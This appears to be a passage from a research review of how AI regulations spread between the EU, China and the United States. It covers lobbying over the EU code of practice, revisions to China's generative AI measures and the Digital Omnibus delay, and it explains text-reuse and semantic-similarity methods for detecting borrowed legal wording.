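The US government was blunter in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025) reported on 26 April that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the code of practice for general-purpose models. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* adds that the Mission called the code "excessively burdensome" in the letter and insisted on its withdrawal. According to PYMNTS's *Trump Administration Pushes EU to Delay AI Regulations* (2025), the Mission also wanted a pause in the Act's phased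 start and offered technical experts to help.

The Commission postponed publication of the code from 2 May until the summer but did not withdraw it, and the duties that the code supports still began on 2 August 2025. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of 'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'* describes numerous criticisms and an intense lobbying campaign by large technology companies, so the letter was at most one cause of the delay, which lasted about ten weeks.

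The letter also came too late to explain the main cuts to the code. The draft of 11 March had already dropped the detailed performance indicators and shortened the list of risks that every signatory must assess, and Fortune (2025) reported on the shift in obligations by 26 March. If Americans caused these cuts, the companies are a more likely cause than the letter. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) summarises a report that blames pressure from large technology firms. The report is by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) objects that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process. Both sources are critical of the companies, but such access is a plausible route for influence.

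American companies and their government wanted somewhat different things. *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* (Kroet, 2025) reported in May that the companies had not changed their attitude to the code. They had to comply with the Act in any case, so they preferred an acceptable code to no code.

Even this letter might have worked partly because the drafters learned from it. MLex's *US critique of EU's AI code of practice is helpful* reports a leading AI scientist's view that the drafters should treat the letter as a set of suggestions. But it arrived in the month President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, so European officials could hardly have read it only as technical advice.

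Companies' private letters would help to distinguish between these explanations, but the Commission has been reluctant to release them. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission tried to withhold routine correspondence between technology companies and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy.

### China's generative AI measures

The CAC published its draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It made unusually large changes to the draft, then issued the final version in July with six other agencies. The measures took effect on 15 August. A lawyer at the international law firm Bird & Bird said the EU had wanted to be first but China "got there first".

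| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI to serve the public in China | Services to the public; exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
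| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee that data are true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to improve the quality of data |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months to stop a repeat | Correct the problem, for example by retraining; no deadline |
| Penalties | Where other laws have none: warnings, suspension, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings, correction orders and suspension; no fines beyond those in other laws |

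The changes on accuracy most likely came from Chinese companies and scholars. Language models produce plausible errors, so no company could have met the draft's standard, and Chinese scholars criticised the standard publicly during the comment period. Domestic companies had the most to lose, because Baidu had released its chatbot in March and Alibaba presented a model on the day the draft came out. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China.

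The government was also changing its emphasis. On 28 April, during the comment period, the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to the development of general AI as well as to its risks. The CAC issued the final text jointly with other agencies, including the planning commission and the science and industry ministries, whose job is to promote technology. The final text added articles encouraging innovation, shared computing power and better training data. These facts would explain the softer text even if there had been no foreign comments.

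Foreign business chambers probably had the clearest interest in the exemption for internal use. An overseas bank or carmaker in China would not want to be regulated as an AI provider just because its staff used a drafting tool. But Chinese companies and universities wanted the same freedom. The comments are unpublished, and no known record connects a chamber's request to the exemption. The final text also added two provisions that went against foreign interests. One lets the CAC have non-compliant services from abroad blocked, and under the other, foreign investors in generative AI must follow China's existing investment rules.

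The CAC could also have taken the idea for its exemption from the EU. The Council's December 2022 text excluded AI research and development from the AI Act, seven months before China issued its final measures. But the Chinese exemption is broader, since it also covers companies that use generative AI internally, and it shares no distinctive wording with the European one.

Italy's data protection authority had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data on 31 March, eleven days before the CAC published its draft. The authority objected to the legal basis for the training data, to inaccurate answers and to the lack of age checks, and the Chinese draft also covers training data, accuracy and young users. The timing alone does not show that the Italian order influenced the draft. Eleven days was very little time for the CAC to write 21 articles, and it had been regulating generated media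 since 2022. At most, the Italian case may have encouraged officials to publish a draft they were already preparing.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed its own large retreat from the AI Act on 19 November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The package postponed the high-risk duties due to begin in August 2026. The Commission wanted to link the new start to the availability of technical standards, with a final deadline, but legislators chose fixed dates of December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Negotiators reached a deal in early May 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the EU completed the amendments before the duties began.

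Missing standards are the simplest explanation. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to finish their work by April 2025, but they were far from ready. Without standards, companies would have had to guess what the Act's general requirements meant in practice. The 2022 American paper warned that goods and services could be held up at the EU's border if the outside bodies that certify some high-risk products were not ready in time. The warning was sound, but the EU did not need it once its own timetable had failed. A&O Shearman notes that many people already considered the August 2026 date unrealistic when the Commission made its proposal.

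European businesses had also been asking for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled out a pause the next day. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's programme, proposed pausing the high-risk stage. The Commission then collected evidence on simplifying its digital rules until 14 October, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In explaining its proposal, the Commission cites competitiveness and the burden on people, businesses and administrations.

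The United States was also applying pressure over the same months. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. The timing therefore fits a response to American pressure as well as a response to Airbus, and officials who gave in to a threat would be unlikely to say so in an explanatory memorandum.

The choice of which duties to postpone is more useful evidence. The Commission postponed the high-risk duties, which affect many European manufacturers, banks and employers, but kept the rules on general-purpose models on schedule. Those rules fall heavily on a few American companies and were the subject of the Mission's letter, so the Commission would have had most reason to relax them if its main aim had been to satisfy Washington. American sellers of recruitment software also gained from the delay, as did American companies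 whose image generators got extra time to add machine-readable marks. But missing standards and the interests of European industry explain the choice better than American demands do.

Legislators also agreed to use the package to ban AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, according to an April note by the Council of the EU (2026). They framed the ban narrowly to avoid covering harmless systems. The public outcry in January over sexualised images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, had made such a ban hard to oppose. Neither the companies, in their call for a pause, nor the Mission, in its letter, had asked for one.

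## Studies that compare many laws at once

Tracing one request into one article of a law is slow and covers only the cases that someone thought to examine. Other researchers collect hundreds of texts and count what they have in common. This gives them a larger sample and makes them less dependent on guesses about where borrowing happened, but a count of similarities usually doesn't show who read whose draft, or when.

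### Local governments in China and the United States

Lin Zhu, Wilson Wong, Alfred Wu and Minqiang Zhu analysed 200 official AI policy documents from 2016 to July 2024, according to a summary by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) at the National University of Singapore. They compared national plans, executive orders and directives with those of eight regions, four in each country.

| | United States | China |
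|---|---|---|
| Leading AI regions | California, Virginia | Beijing, Guangdong |
| Less developed regions | Montana, South Dakota | Qinghai, Ningxia |

The team read the documents to record each government's goals, strategies and partners, then used software to find recurring terms and the links between them, such as whether "government", "university" and "industry" appear together. At the national level, the US government funded research and issued voluntary guidance, while China's government worked from a 2017 master plan. Regional policies were more alike across the two countries. California and Guangdong both built ties with universities and technology companies, and Montana and Qinghai both wrote modest, general policies. The researchers conclude that wealth and technical capacity matter more than the political system.

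Pairing rich and poor regions is the most useful part of the design, because if regions converge independently, those with similar resources should choose similar policies. But borrowing could produce the same pattern, since rich regions have more officials to follow foreign policy and more companies and universities with contacts abroad. Counting terms can't distinguish borrowing from independent convergence. The authors' explanation, that governments with the same problems often find similar solutions "even without direct coordination", is plausible, but they did not test it against borrowing.

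Galton's problem also applies here because the eight regions are not independent cases. The Chinese regions all work under the 2017 plan, and many US states adapt federal frameworks such as NIST's. Most of the similarities concern how to promote AI. A governor who wants an AI industry will probably turn to the local university regardless of what other governments do, so the finding does little to explain why two governments would require the same kind of label.

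Faveri and Bhasin (2026) compared 74 national strategies in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* and found that 71 supported AI research and 68 supported ethical use. Two strategies picked at random would both support research about 92 per cent of the time, so sharing that goal is not evidence of contact between governments. The strategies differed more on human rights and public participation. Faveri and Bhasin warn that analysts who ignore timing may mistake coincidence for communication.

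### AGORA and Digital Policy Alert

AGORA, an archive that Georgetown University's CSET runs through its Emerging Technology Observatory, provides the full text of many AI laws, regulations and standards. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) used 947 of its documents. The archive has kept growing, and the Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) reached version 1.30.0 in June.

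The Emerging Technology Observatory aims to include in its archive every US federal AI law and regulation proposed or enacted since 2020, according to its *Documentation*. Staff add state and foreign documents "ad hoc". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* uses a language model to classify the archive's documents. It warns that most of them are US federal texts and that the patterns are not representative of the world.

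Two other limitations of AGORA matter for research on borrowing. It leaves out general laws that predate modern machine learning, which are often the domestic sources of AI rules. Someone who used only AGORA to compare European and Chinese risk tiers might credit the AI Act for the names of TC260's levels, because AGORA omits their likely source, China's Emergency Response Law of 2007. Its dates can also mislead. The entry for the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) gives 7 March 2025 as the date of both proposal and enactment, although the CAC had published its draft in September 2024.

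Digital Policy Alert is better for dates. Its staff have documented more than 16,000 policy changes since 2021 in over 50 jurisdictions, from first draft to repeal, and check each entry against official sources. For the labelling standard, Digital Policy Alert's *China* gives separate dates for the start and end of the consultation, adoption and entry into force. However, the total counts each step separately, so one rule can add several changes, and it includes digital taxes, data protection and competition cases. The descriptions are short, so they are more useful for a chronology than for comparing wording.

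Other collections cover many jurisdictions or have many documents for each, but not both. *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (Ford, Rane and Leavy, 2026) covers 68 jurisdictions with 242 documents, an average of fewer than four each. Langehennig and Roney (2026) found 3,124 AI bills in American state legislatures alone, about three times as many documents as AGORA has for the whole world.

### How a computer finds copied passages

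Political scientists developed the method for American bills, which exist in large numbers and in one language. Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, applied it to about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015. The usual steps are:

1. Cut each text into overlapping word sequences by sliding a window along it one word at a time. With a ten-word window, a section of 200 words gives 191 sequences.
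2. Pick the pairs worth comparing. An earlier study of Congress kept only pairs of bills that shared at least five ten-word sequences. Linder and colleagues thought this too strict and used a search engine to find the 500 bills most similar to each one. Some shortcut is necessary, because even the alignment step of *STEREO* (2021), a search for reused text in 4.2 million scientific papers, took three and a half months of computing.
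3. Align the two texts. The program adds points for each matching word, subtracts points for each mismatch or gap, and keeps the passage with the highest total. Biologists invented this procedure to compare genes.
4. Reduce the score of standard legal phrases. Linder and colleagues compared each matching passage with 1,000 others chosen at random and used the formula: adjusted score = raw score × (1 − average similarity to the 1,000).

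New York's companion law requires a reminder notice "at least every three hours for continuing AI companion interactions". California's reminder rule uses the same wording but ends with "companion chatbot interactions". Each phrase has ten words, so comparing ten-word sequences finds no match. Comparing four-word sequences gives seven from each phrase, of which the first four are identical. The two phrases share 4 of 10 distinct sequences, or 40 per cent.

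Suppose the alignment program adds 2 points for each match and subtracts 1 for each mismatch or gap. If it stops at "continuing", it has seven matches and 14 points. If it skips "AI" in one text and "chatbot" in the other, it can also match "companion" and "interactions". It then has nine matches and two gaps, or 16 points, so it keeps the longer passage.

The last step barely changes this score. If the passage has an average similarity of 0.1 to the random ones, its final score is 14.4 points. An opening formula such as "Be It Enacted by the Senate and General Assembly" would start higher, with 18 points for nine matching words, but it resembles many other passages. With an average similarity of 0.6, its final score would be only 7.2.

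A second pair of laws shows what the score leaves out. The AI Act defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and California's labelling law uses the same ten words, except that it has "infer" instead of "infers".

| Pair | Shared four-word sequences | Raw alignment score | Likely history |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York and California, companion reminder | 4 of 10 | 16 | One copied the other, or both used a model text |
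| AI Act and California, definition of AI | 6 of 8 | 18 | Both follow the OECD |

The definitions score higher, although neither government needed to read the other's law. The last step makes this harder to sort out, because as more legislatures adopt the OECD's wording, the program will increasingly treat it as a standard legal phrase and lower its score. The most widespread borrowings may therefore become the hardest to detect.

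Linder and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 bills that a national association of state legislatures had grouped by subject. The alignment scores identified pairs from the same group with an accuracy of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.06 for guessing and 0.15 for a simpler method that ignores word order. A high score is good evidence that two bills are related, but the method missed most of the related pairs, so a low score is little evidence that they are unrelated.

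### What the method finds in American AI bills

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), a report by the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, compared 1,804 state and federal AI bills with three model bills. The model bills came from the software company Workday, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and ALEC, a conservative network of state legislators. A bill counted as highly similar if it contained close matches for at least ten sentences of a model bill.

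The clearest match to a model bill was the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which the Lawyers' Committee had endorsed. It follows the committee's model almost sentence for sentence and in the same order, but omits the section on data security. Only about 25 of the 1,804 bills were highly similar to any of the three models. The number of bills like Workday's fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025, after critical press coverage.

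The method also missed cases. Journalists had listed Connecticut's SB 2 among the bills resembling Workday's, but it fell below the threshold of ten sentences. Pham and colleagues used only the latest version of each bill, and so missed passages that legislators had already removed. Legislators removed much of the European wording from Colorado's 2024 bill within a month, so a comparison of final texts would understate how much its drafters had copied.

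Kim also found limited reuse between states in *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, a 2025 dissertation on more than 600 state bills. Legislators more often reintroduced their own state's earlier bills or filed duplicates in the same session. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that copying between states was rare and mostly involved definitions. The paper covers the same years and number of bills as the dissertation, so the two results probably come from one project and should count as one piece of evidence.

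There could still be heavy copying among the most important laws despite these low rates, because the samples include so many minor bills. Langehennig and Roney found that one in four state AI bills only sets up a task force, study or report. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* reports that a Massachusetts bill on the largest models reproduces California's text, while most other bills on these models add provisions of their own.

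### Why it works badly between Chinese and English

Pham and colleagues excluded Puerto Rico's bills because most are in Spanish, which their software could not read. Translating the texts first doesn't solve the problem, because translation can hide copying. Suppose a Chinese drafter had copied California's "latent disclosure" as 隐式标识, the term in the CAC's labelling rules. China Law Translate, whose English version AGORA uses, renders that term as "implicit labels", so the copy and the original would have no word in common. A translator who knows European law might also choose European phrases, creating matches that the Chinese drafters never intended.

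The method would therefore easily find the CAC reusing its own blockchain rules in the algorithm registry, since both texts are in Chinese, but it would miss a sentence translated from a foreign law. This would make Chinese rules look more home-grown than they are. A program could also search for numbers and the order of items in a list, which survive translation better than wording does.

Newer methods compare meaning instead of words. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents a direction in space. The similarity score for two sentences is the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. A multilingual model can compare Chinese and English sentences this way, but it gives high scores to any two sentences on the same subject. It would probably rate the Chinese and Californian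 rules on hidden marks as very similar even if the drafters of each knew nothing of the other.

Researchers also have no baseline of independently written AI laws for judging such a score, and the score depends on which model produces it. Albayrakoglu (2026), in *Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics*, used eight models to compare the AI Act with encyclopaedia descriptions of ethical theories, and had to combine the models' rankings because their raw scores were on different scales.

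Some researchers have tried to distinguish texts that share a topic from texts that share an idea. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) tested a trained model on pairs of sections from health-care bills in Congress. People had sorted the pairs into groups, including "Same Topic, Different Idea". Even a model that sorted such pairs perfectly would show only that two legislatures had the same idea, not that one got it from the other. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) uses a language model to rate pairs of safety documents from 0 to 5 for each of 15 activities, which measures whether they cover the same topics.

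### Comparisons of all three jurisdictions

No published study appears to have searched for copied passages across Chinese, EU and American AI laws. The closest is Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, who measured which terms occur near one another in official texts from 2023 to 2025. They moved a 15-word window through each set and calculated how much more often two terms appear together than chance would predict:

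score = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both. If two terms each appear in 10 per cent of windows and together in 5 per cent, the score is 1.61 / 3.00, or about 0.54. The score is 0 when two terms occur together only as often as expected by chance.

The term most closely tied to "safety" was "health" in the EU texts (0.52), "robustness" in the American ones (0.38) and "stability" in the Chinese ones (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things. Their choice of documents explains part of this, since the AI Act is a product-safety law and the Chinese rules of those years mostly concern generated content. The Chinese word *anquan* also means both safety and security. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic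 Analysis* (2025) reviews an earlier comparison of the three, which grouped words into topics and also found significant differences in priorities. Neither result is evidence against the borrowing of individual mechanisms.

### The AI Act's influence on other countries

Data protection laws in other countries are still the best benchmark for what clear copying from the EU looks like. Siegmann and Anderljung concluded in 2022 that the GDPR had influenced the law of more than five countries, mostly because governments found the European blueprint attractive. Even here the dates need checking. In a passage about the GDPR, Chun and colleagues give the Philippines' Data Privacy Act of 2012 as an example of a country adopting EU law, but the EU adopted the GDPR four years later. Any European source must have been the EU's 1995 data protection directive or the Commission's January 2012 proposal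 for the GDPR.

The evidence that the AI Act has spread is looser. Musthafa and Arundhati (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance Beyond Borders*, compare legal texts and conclude that some countries have adopted its provisions and that ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, has included elements of it in cooperative policy documents. Shared elements are weaker evidence than the matching sentences in Colorado's bill.

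*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), on four African countries, examines how the Act reaches companies through contracts and supply chains, for example when a bank buys AI from a European vendor. A search of national laws for copied text would miss this influence.

Shared sources also complicate these comparisons. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers countries from Brazil to South Korea. Of the 20, 14 belong to the OECD's Global Partnership on AI and 16 have joined the Friends group of the Hiroshima process, which produced the G7 code of conduct, so similarities to the EU's AI Act may come from one of those bodies. The sample also includes France and Germany, where the Act applies directly, so similarities there are not evidence of influence abroad.
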